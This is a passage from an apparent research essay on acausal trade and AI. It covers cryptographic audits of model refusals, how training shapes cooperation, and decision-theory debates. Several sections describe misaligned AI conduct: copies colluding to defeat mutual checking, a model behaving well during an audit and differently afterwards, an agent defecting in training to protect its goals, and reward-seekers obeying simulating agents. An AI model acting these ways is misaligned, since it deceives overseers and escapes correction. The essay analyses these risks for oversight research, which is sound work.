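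Proving times have fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) called zero-knowledge proofs impractical for language models because an earlier system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving a 2,000-token reply one token at a time would have taken 18 days. Newer systems prove a whole reply at once. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) does this for GPT-2, a much smaller model, at about 174 tokens a minute.

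Checking only part of the calculation takes even less computation. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, proves each layer of the network separately, so an auditor with little time can check the layers that matter most, though Wang says that a full guarantee requires checking them all. If an operator has tampered with one layer and the auditor checks a random half, the auditor will miss the tampering half the time. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies sampled proofs to a model with 70 billion parameters, but reports only one run at that size. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to every intermediate value in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals the values along a path through the network. The proof also reveals the weights on that path, so the model is not kept fully secret.

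All these systems prove that a committed network produced a particular reply to a particular prompt. If the reply is "defect", the proof does not show what the network would have done with a better offer.

### Auditing a refusal

An auditor can learn more by choosing the prompts after the developers have committed to the weights. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, use this order to stop developers from fitting a model to the test:

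1. The auditor chooses a scoring rule and the range of scores that will pass.
2. The developers commit to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test examples.
4. The developers prove what score the committed model gets on them.

One of their example scoring rules checks whether a model refuses harmful requests. An auditor could instead use prompts that describe acausal deals and score the probability the model assigns to refusing them.

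For a 512-token example, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. They added up the times of operations measured separately on synthetic data, so a complete system may be slower. For the smaller models, running the 300 random tests described earlier one at a time would take three to five hours. The three million tests needed to catch very rare exceptions would take four to six years on one processor.

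If the proof reveals only a total score, one accepted deal can go unnoticed among hundreds of refusals, so the auditor should also ask for the worst result. A model that recognises the test can also refuse trades during the audit and accept them afterwards. Liang and colleagues warn against treating such a certificate as a general guarantee of safety.

An auditor could build a better test from one of their scoring rules, which measures fairness as the difference between a model's losses on two sets of examples. The same formula could help show whether a model's choice depends on its correlation with its partner, as an EDT program's does and a CDT program's doesn't. One set of prompts would describe a partner that matches the model's choice 50% of the time, and the other a partner that matches it 90% of the time. A CDT model should get about the same score on both. So would a model that always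 cooperates, so the auditor needs to see the two scores as well as the difference.

Developers might also want to prove how they trained the network, for example that it practised on games in which defecting earned more. This is much harder. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that training takes a long time, often involves randomness, and proceeds in steps that depend on earlier ones. Liang and colleagues cite a system, Kaizen, that takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step on a network with 10 million parameters. Fine-tuning is faster to prove if it changes only a small add-on to a fixed model. Xia and colleagues report two to four minutes per step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, which is still about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving ten thousand such steps would take two to four weeks.

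*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that a proof of training also makes the training method public, because the verifier has to know what it is checking. The proof establishes what training rewarded but not what the network learned. The same training run, with the same record, could produce either of the two oracles that Rubi and Johannes describe, one causal and one acausal.

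### Claims about every input

Some proofs do cover infinitely many inputs. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system for proving that a classifier is robust, meaning that its answer stays the same for every input within a small distance of a given one. The table compares PANDA with the systems above. The systems ran on different hardware, so their times are only roughly comparable.

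| | Solberg | Liang and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 32 billion | 1.1–1.5 billion | 2.9 million |
| What the proof establishes | This prompt led to this output | The model gets this score on the auditor's examples | No input close to this one changes the answer |
| Proving time | 92.5 s | 41–59 s | 226 s |
| Proof size | 134.8 MiB | 17–20 MiB | 17 MB |
| Checking time | 19 s | Under 0.5 s | 9.6 s |

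PANDA builds on a method called CROWN, which traps each neuron's output between two straight lines and carries these bounds through the network. A toy example shows how it can fail. ReLU(z), a common building block, equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network takes a number x between −1 and 1, and accepts a deal if

ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x)

is above 0.7. The highest possible value is 0.5, so the network always refuses. But CROWN knows only that the first term is at most 0.75x + 0.75 and the second is at least x. The difference is therefore at most 0.75 − 0.25x, which reaches 1 when x is −1. Because 1 is above 0.7, CROWN can't certify the refusal, even though it is real.

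Treating positive and negative x separately lowers the bound to 0.5 in each case and settles the question. But each additional neuron can double the number of cases. FairProof, an earlier system that works through all of them, can handle only about 100 parameters. Zhong and colleagues note that deciding every such question is NP-hard, so probably no method is always fast. PANDA stays fast by leaving some true claims unproved.

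A certificate of refusal for a language model is a long way off. Qwen2.5-32B is about 11,000 times the size of PANDA's largest network. PANDA's running time also grows with the cube of the number of neurons per layer, so a network ten times as wide takes about a thousand times as long. Zhong and colleagues prove their results for a rounded version of the network and rely on experiments to argue that the original behaves the same way.

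Specifying the inputs may be a bigger obstacle than size. PANDA's claims concern inputs close to one known input, such as slightly altered versions of a picture. An offer of acausal trade can be worded in countless ways, most of which aren't small changes to any one prompt. Nobody has a mathematical description of the prompts that contain such an offer, which a proof covering all of them would need.

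Developers could avoid some of this by having the network only make predictions and leaving the choice to a short hand-written program. That program could follow CDT or AFDT, and a formal proof could cover all of it. But the network would still supply the payoffs and probabilities. If it had learned to favour a deal, its numbers could make the program accept, even though the proof would still hold.

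### How language models reason about these games

Even without proofs, developers can ask a model what it would do in Newcomb-like problems, which MacDermott and colleagues define as those in which an act is evidence about things it doesn't cause. In 2024 Oesterheld and several co-authors published a set of questions about such problems. Some have answers that all decision theorists accept, while others are disputed. Models that did better on the questions with agreed answers tended to lean towards EDT on the disputed ones.

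That suggests capable models may not refuse acausal trade by default. But the finding is a correlation among models that are now old, and it covers only what they say they would choose. Claude Haiku 4.5's conflicting transcripts also suggest that a model may lack a settled view.

More recent evidence comes from Tim Chan, who published the research note *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* in August 2025. Commenting on someone else's experiment, Chan wrote that some recent models tend to think about superrationality and acausal decision theories when they face a game, which seems to help them avoid defecting against identical copies. He thought this was much less useful between different models, because cooperation at a distance also takes other, possibly quite advanced, abilities. A model that assumes others will reason as it does may cooperate with one that defects, and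 Chan saw some evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5 was vulnerable to this.

In the staples and paperclips game, a model that made this mistake would get 0 and its opponent 11. So the models Chan describes are inclined to trade but not yet good at it. If different models fail to collude today, they may be failing because they predict one another badly, and better models could overcome that. Skill matters less between copies of one model, which should worry developers who plan to have copies check each other's work.

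These observations come from games described to the model, often with the payoffs and the opponent's similarity stated. They don't establish that a model would notice a chance to trade during ordinary work, or act on it. A more exact test of the decision rule would vary the stated probability of a match from 50% to 60%. With the payoffs in Armstrong's game, an EDT agent should switch from defecting to cooperating at 55%, while a CDT agent should defect throughout. Cooperation at every probability might just reflect a tendency to be nice.

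### What training rewards

Training may push models towards refusal even if nobody intends it to. One commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* expects ordinary reinforcement learning to teach defection, but says this depends on whether training selects single actions or whole policies.

Policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, makes an action more likely if it earned more reward than expected. Suppose a network plays the staples and paperclips game against its own copy, and each cooperates with probability s. On average, cooperating earns 10s and defecting earns 10s + 1, so each update makes defection more likely, whatever s is. The copy changes too, so the average reward, 1 + 9s, falls from 10 towards 1 as cooperation disappears. The updates don't correct this, because they compare actions with the other player's behaviour held fixed, just as a CDT agent does.

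The commenter expects the same in Parfit's hitchhiker. A network that has reached town earns slightly more in episodes where it doesn't pay, so training makes it pay less often. Drivers who can predict this then stop picking it up.

Selecting whole policies can have the opposite effect. In population-based training, developers train many versions of a network and keep those with the highest total reward. If every version plays only against its own copy, a cooperator earns 10 and a defector earns 1, so the cooperators survive. Now suppose that a version meets its own copy with probability m and otherwise meets a random member of the population, a fraction x of which cooperates. The average rewards are then

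cooperator: 10m + 10(1 − m)x

defector: 1 + 10(1 − m)x

The cooperator does better when m is above 0.1, which is nearly the same condition as for an EDT agent.

In the simplest case of policy-gradient training, the arithmetic supports the commenter's expectation. But if developers train a team of agents on the team's total reward, even policy-gradient training favours cooperation, because cooperating adds 10 to the partner's score and takes only 1 from the agent's own. Developers also select whole policies when they compare finished models and release the one with the best results. If those comparisons include tasks that copies of a model do together, models that cooperate with their copies will have an advantage.

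The commenter bases this prediction on how the updates work and reports no experiment. The prediction assumes that the agent isn't guarding its goals against training. An agent that was guarding them could defect in every training game to avoid being changed, and still be willing to trade later.

The commenter cites *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, by Krueger and colleagues, for the claim that selection among policies can produce collusion. The paper includes a test based on the prisoner's dilemma in which, as in the button game, an agent's action affects a later episode. Another comment on the post cites the same paper to argue that rewarding myopic behaviour is very unlikely to produce myopic reasoning until researchers better understand what training tends to create, and that developers will probably have to base rewards on the network's internal workings. Both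 comments could be right, because training could reliably teach a network to defect in games like those it practised on but leave its reasoning about unfamiliar deals almost unconstrained.

### Rewards from far away

Simulating agents are a harder problem. According to the commenter, policy-gradient training favours ignoring them, but the pressure may be weak or nil. The commenter guesses that a simulating agent will usually want the same behaviour that training rewards. For example, a simulating agent that wants the network to be deployed will want it to do well in training. A network that behaves well for the simulating agent's reward then acts the same as one that behaves well for the developers' reward, so training can't favour either.

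The question here is the title of a February 2026 forum post, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes a reward-seeker as an AI that cares only about the reward for its current actions. Different instances generally share no goal, which removes one motive for collusion. But Clippy and Stapley don't share a goal either, and a reward-seeker can still want what a distant party offers.

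Whether a reward-seeker responds may depend on what it counts as reward. If it seeks only the number that its developers' training process records, an outsider has nothing to offer it. If it seeks a high number from whatever process is scoring it, a simulating agent can reward it, because that agent controls the score inside the simulation. A reward-seeker of the second kind that assigns a 20% probability to being simulated would face the same calculation as the agent in the earlier example, and would comply. Developers can learn little from training about which kind they have, because they supply all the reward during training.

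Reward-seekers are one type of what Redwood Research calls fitness-seekers, AIs that want influence through being deployed, or something that closely leads to it. Redwood Research thinks many fitness-seekers would be satisfied with modest or trivial resources. If so, developers may be able to give them enough that distant offers add little, whereas an agent that always wants more would remain open to a larger offer. Armstrong recommended a bounded utility function for the same reason.

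Developers could try to train the response away by inventing offers from distant agents whose wishes conflict with the training reward, then penalising the network whenever it does what those agents want. The network might learn to ignore all such offers, or it might learn only that agents invented by its developers never deliver what they offer.

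## What refusal costs, and the case for allowing acausal trade

Training a network to ignore distant offers is worthwhile only if accepting them would do more harm than good. Oesterheld thinks accepting some of them would do a great deal of good.

In Oesterheld's main example, an agent cares only about reducing suffering, and its world has little suffering left. It can keep reducing suffering, which adds 1 to its own utility, or it can create a happy society that makes art and does science, which adds 100 to the utility of agents elsewhere who care about such things. Another agent cares about art and has almost run out of ways to make its own world more interesting. That world still has wars and blood sports, and the agent could relieve much of the suffering while giving up little. If the two agents reason alike, each does far better when both help.

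Suppose that n agents make perfectly correlated choices. Each can create B units of utility for itself, or H units for each of k agents picked at random from the group. If they all help, there are n helpers, and each picks any given agent with probability k/n. Every agent can then expect

n × (k/n) × H = kH

so helping is better whenever kH is greater than B. An agent that follows this rule gives its own values no priority over anyone else's. Agents that defect don't appear in the formula.

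The gains are harder to collect when the agents' situations differ. In another of Oesterheld's examples, three players with correlated choices can send one another cake but no messages. The first likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, the second likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and the third likes both equally. Counting a cake of the less-liked flavour as 1, one possible exchange is:

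| Player | Has at first | Value | Has afterwards | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 3 | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla | 5 |
| Second | 3 vanilla | 3 | 1 strawberry | 4 |
| Third | 1 strawberry | 1 | 2 vanilla | 2 |

Everyone gains, but infinitely many other divisions would also benefit everyone, and the players have to settle on one without talking. Oesterheld proposes that they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, which still requires choosing the weights. Multiplying an agent's utility function by 100 doesn't change the agent's preferences, but it makes the function count for 100 times as much in the sum. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* treats the choice of a compromise as a bargaining problem between agents who are unsure of one another's values and circumstances.

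Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives another reason to expect gains. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. Suppose a dollar is worth 1 to a person who spends it on herself, and 0.05 to each of 100 people if she spends it on reducing poverty. Each person would rather keep her dollar than give alone, but if all 100 give a dollar, each gets 5 instead of 1. Forethought tentatively concludes that people should encourage evidential cooperation, its name for the kind of cooperation Oesterheld describes.

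Oesterheld thinks that perhaps the most important practical step is to ensure that future superintelligent systems reason correctly about decision theory, by which he means that they should cooperate through acausal trade. An AI system designed to refuse such trade could not do this.

### Do similar reasoners want different things?

This cooperation needs agents that reason alike but have different values, and such agents may be rare. Buhler (2023), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, argues that two agents' choices are linked only if the agents accept compatible decision theories, process information in much the same way, and have seen compatible evidence. A person may respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood or who presents it, so even her own choices on two days might not be linked.

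Buhler compares this to evolution. Two animals that look and behave the same usually have a common ancestor, and much less often converged from separate origins. Likewise, an agent whose choices are linked to yours probably resembles you in other ways, including its values, which leaves little to trade. If its values differ, you probably can't predict them well enough to help. Buhler accepts that people should cooperate this way in theory. He published the essay with a warning that it doesn't necessarily reflect his current views.

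DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, also thinks that agents may be much more correlated with those who share their values. He applies his doubts to humans, early AI systems, and probably advanced superintelligences.

Oesterheld anticipated the objection that only near-copies of an agent would reach the same conclusion about cooperating. He sees no reason for that limit, since an agent can follow evidential decision theory whatever it values.

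A short calculation shows how much correlation the trade needs. Cooperating is evidence that agents with different values will help you, but it is also evidence that agents who share your values will stop working on them. Suppose that your values are rare, and that cooperators divide their help according to how common each set of values is. Let G be the value of the help divided by what the helper gives up. Let R be how much more your choice tells you about agents who share your values than about other agents. The ratio of expected gain to expected loss is then

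G / R

If help is worth three times what the helper gives up and R is 2, cooperating gains 1.5 times as much as it loses. In the example about suffering and art, G is 100, so cooperating is worthwhile unless R is above 100. R could easily be that high if only near-copies are correlated with you. Nobody seems to have a way to measure R.

Oesterheld also argues that weak correlations are enough because there are so many agents. Even if 99.99% of them are uncorrelated with you, there might be a billion who aren't. If your cooperation makes each of that billion one percentage point more likely to cooperate, you can expect 10 million more cooperators. The number of agents raises the stakes but doesn't affect the ratio, because a larger universe also contains more agents who share your values.

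### The double decrease

Armstrong expected to find subtle theoretical questions when he wrote a series of posts about acausal trade, but most of the difficulties he found were practical. Agents may be so unusual that nobody can guess they exist. Their goals may be hard to satisfy together, or they may have incompatible decision procedures or ideas of fairness. Some designers may have built their agents to refuse to trade. Still, he allowed that the number of possible agents might be so large that plenty of trade happens anyway.

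These obstacles compound. In Armstrong's model, each agent sits in its own room and never meets the others, but can give up some of its own utility to increase theirs. Each further unit an agent gives reduces its own utility by more than the last. After giving x units, it loses utility at a rate of x per further unit, so giving g units reduces its own utility by g²/2 in total.

If two such agents are certain that both exist, each gives 1 unit, at a cost of 0.5, and receives 1. If each thinks the other exists only with probability q, a promise to match its gift is worth only q per unit. Each therefore stops giving when the next unit would cost q. It gives q units at a cost of q²/2, and expects to receive q units with probability q, so its expected gain is

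q² − q²/2 = q²/2

| Chance that the partner exists | Units each gives | Cost | Expected return | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Halving the chance that a partner exists cuts the gain from acausal trade to a quarter. Armstrong calls this the double decrease, because an agent can expect fewer partners and each one gives less.

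The effect depends on the agents being able to adjust how much they give. In the staples and paperclips game, the favour is always ten items, so as Stapley's existence becomes less likely, Clippy at first keeps doing the full favour and then stops altogether.

It also depends on uncertainty about each partner. If an agent knows that it has n partners and helping one doesn't make it easier to help another, each agent gains n/2, so halving the group only halves the gain. Armstrong expects the gain to fall more steeply when one act can serve several partners at once. For example, one partner might value athletic achievement and another friendship, and a team of close friends winning a match would please both. Without one of these partners, the same effort would do only one favour instead of two.

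### Would easy refusal reduce trade everywhere?

After devising the modified utility p′, Armstrong wondered, in what he called an amusing thought, whether he had just imposed a tariff on acausal trade everywhere. He had vaguely assumed that all agents might turn themselves into acausal traders. If designers can easily prevent this, there may be far fewer traders than he had thought, and those that remain should expect fewer partners and offer less.

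The arithmetic supports him if designers actually use the method. If they exclude a fraction a of the agents that would otherwise have traded, his model multiplies each remaining trader's gain by (1 − a)². Excluding a fifth of traders reduces the others' gains by 36%, and excluding nine tenths reduces them by 99%.

But designers won't necessarily want to use a method just because it is easy, and using it on a CDT agent removes no trader, since that agent wouldn't trade acausally anyway. The exclusion also has to last. One commenter thought that few people's estimates would change much. He added that a better understanding of refusal might even increase trade for a while, by helping agents predict one another, and that everyone would eventually work all this out anyway. This last point seems right, because designers in other universes can't read Armstrong's post and would have to think of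 the barrier themselves. The post can only change what people here expect of those designers.

Oesterheld's formula also suggests that some trades would survive widespread refusal. Suppose helpers can't tell traders from refusers, so only a fraction t of their help reaches traders. Helping is then worthwhile if tkH is greater than B. In the example where help is worth 100 and the helper gives up 1 to provide it, t only has to exceed 1%. If 98% of agents refuse, the other 2% still do better by helping, although each expects to receive 2 instead of 100. Armstrong's conclusion therefore holds best for agents that can adjust their favours a little at a time. When the favour is fixed and very valuable, refusal reduces traders' gains well before it is common enough to stop them from trading.

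### Particular partners and general norms

*Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a 2026 forum post, presents acausal trades as ordinary bets on weak evidence. In its example, a student of history learns of a lost civilisation that gave money to charity in return for apples left in certain places. If she thinks its descendants still keep the custom, leaving an apple might be a good bet.

Several commenters objected that this isn't an acausal trade, because the descendants pay only if they find an apple. When nobody can check, she also needs a reason to think that their payment depends on what she does. Otherwise, she might as well keep the apple. Another objection was that there are far too many possible partners to consider, since for every civilisation that wants an apple in some spot, another might want the spot kept clear. A commenter compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people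 should believe in God for the sake of an infinite reward. That argument doesn't account for rival gods with other demands.

Andrew Critch, who studied the programs DUPOC and CUPOD with Dennis and Russell, avoids much of this problem by focusing less on particular partners. He thinks it is more efficient to ask what distant civilisations in general would value or tolerate, since many of them may then reward the same act. He calls the resulting norms "acausal normalcy" and thinks moral philosophy has long been looking for them, very approximately.

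He also thinks that agents don't need to simulate each other to agree on a norm, because arguments about each other are cheaper and needn't go on forever. He cites Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem. Let x be the statement that everyone keeps some norm, and write P(x) for "x has a proof". Suppose that everyone will keep the norm if there is a proof that P(x) would make x true:

1. If x is true, then "P(x) implies x" is true too.
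2. So a proof of x can be turned into a proof of "P(x) implies x".
3. By assumption, a proof of "P(x) implies x" makes x true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together show that P(x) implies x.
5. Step 4 is itself a proof of "P(x) implies x".
6. By step 3, x is true.

Critch expects many of these norms to involve respect for boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin or a national border. For example, a civilisation should get another's consent before visiting it. He believes that no powerful secret about acausal trade remains dangerous after careful thought. He thinks the idea has distressed people mostly because others presented it with too much attention to the worst possible trades.

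Wei Dai asked why civilisations would settle on norms when they could merge their utility functions, and suggested that most of the traders might be unaligned AI systems. Critch replied that merging already requires norms, because the parties must decide whether to add or multiply their utilities and how to deal with an agent that has exaggerated its preferences to get a larger share. Another critic pointed out that human moral philosophy reflects human biases. For example, most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals for some reason unknown to us, and there would then be a norm against them. The critic also found little mathematical support for the central role of boundaries.

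Critch thinks civilisations can influence the norms by refusing certain kinds of trade, as countries do with embargoes. An agent that refuses all acausal trade would give up that influence. But a CDT agent can still respect boundaries because its designers gave it that goal, without considering distant civilisations. If Critch is right that the norms are mostly ones people already endorse, an agent with good values would keep most of them anyway. He doesn't expect AI systems to discover and obey the norms automatically, so designers would have to supply those values whether or not the agent trades acausally.

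### Copies, threats and independence

The objection about too many partners doesn't apply to copies of a single AI system. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* presents such copies as natural trading partners, but developers have the most reason to prevent deals between copies if they want them to check one another's work.

Oesterheld measures the benefits of trade by the traders' own values. Developers share in those benefits if their system has good goals. Otherwise, by allowing trade, they may only be helping the system get what it wants. A system with bad goals might still do some good through trade if enough of its distant partners cared about people, but its developers could hardly rely on that.

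Refusal also protects against some extortion, which Armstrong still listed among the unsolved problems of acausal trade. Cooperation that rests only on correlation may be less vulnerable to it. In the discussion of the forum post *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, one participant doubted that commitment races make much sense for this kind of cooperation. An agent that cooperates because similar agents will do the same isn't trying to commit before they do. Most of the exclusions would block this cooperation along with the riskier deals. They would also make the agent forgo any rewards from an agent simulating it, and *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade* argues that ours is the kind of world that traders would simulate.

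### If refusing isn't a mistake

Defenders of CDT deny that an agent gives up anything by refusing. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines that you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and that you will never face such a situation again. Under FDT, you shouldn't pay, because a person who wouldn't pay would probably not have been blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, because you have already been blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. By the same reasoning, Clippy never had a choice between ten paperclips and one, because it couldn't affect what Stapley did.

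Yudkowsky and Soares answer that FDT agents end up better off. Schwarz replies that this depends on the comparison. Among agents who have already received the demand, those who pay do better. Over a whole lifetime, agents known to refuse may do better because they receive fewer demands, but not in a world where somebody punishes FDT agents. Schwarz also describes a man deciding whether to have a child, whose father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Having a child will make the man miserable, but if following FDT meant not having children, he would probably never have been born. He values existing, so if he follows FDT he will have the child and be worse off than a CDT agent would be.

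Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. Oesterheld cites a survey of professional philosophers in which about 30% favoured taking both of Newcomb's boxes and 20% favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both, but Oesterheld finds the arguments against CDT much more convincing.

Schwarz would get cooperation by changing what the agent wants. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, Twinky and her clone each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. If Twinky cares as much about her clone's sentence as about her own, she wants to minimize their combined sentence, which is two years if both stay silent and ten otherwise. Staying silent is then never worse for her than confessing, and it is better if her clone also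 stays silent, so even a CDT agent with these preferences has reason to cooperate.

Similarly, a CDT Clippy makes staples if it values a staple at more than a tenth of a paperclip. But it does so even if Stapley gives nothing back, and designers who want only paperclips have no causal reason to build it that way for the sake of distant partners. Schwarz has in mind worlds like ours, where agents meet and can benefit from a reputation for caring about others. His solution relies on generosity instead of trade, and the designers have to decide in advance which agents deserve it.

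Developers face the same dispute when they decide whether to install an exclusion. If they reason causally, they will conclude that their decision has no effect on distant agents, so an exclusion can prevent deals among copies without losing any gains from distant trade. If they use EDT, they will treat installing an exclusion as evidence that similar developers elsewhere are doing the same, and should expect less help from the agents those developers build.

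Designers might try to postpone the question by building an agent that refuses acausal trade now and removing the exclusion once they understand such trade better. An updateless agent would lose only the trades it missed in the meantime, since it could still adopt the policy that looked best at the outset. An EDT agent could lose more. If it had meanwhile learned what the other agents were going to do, it would no longer have a reason to cooperate, like a player who has heard the postal worker's forecast.
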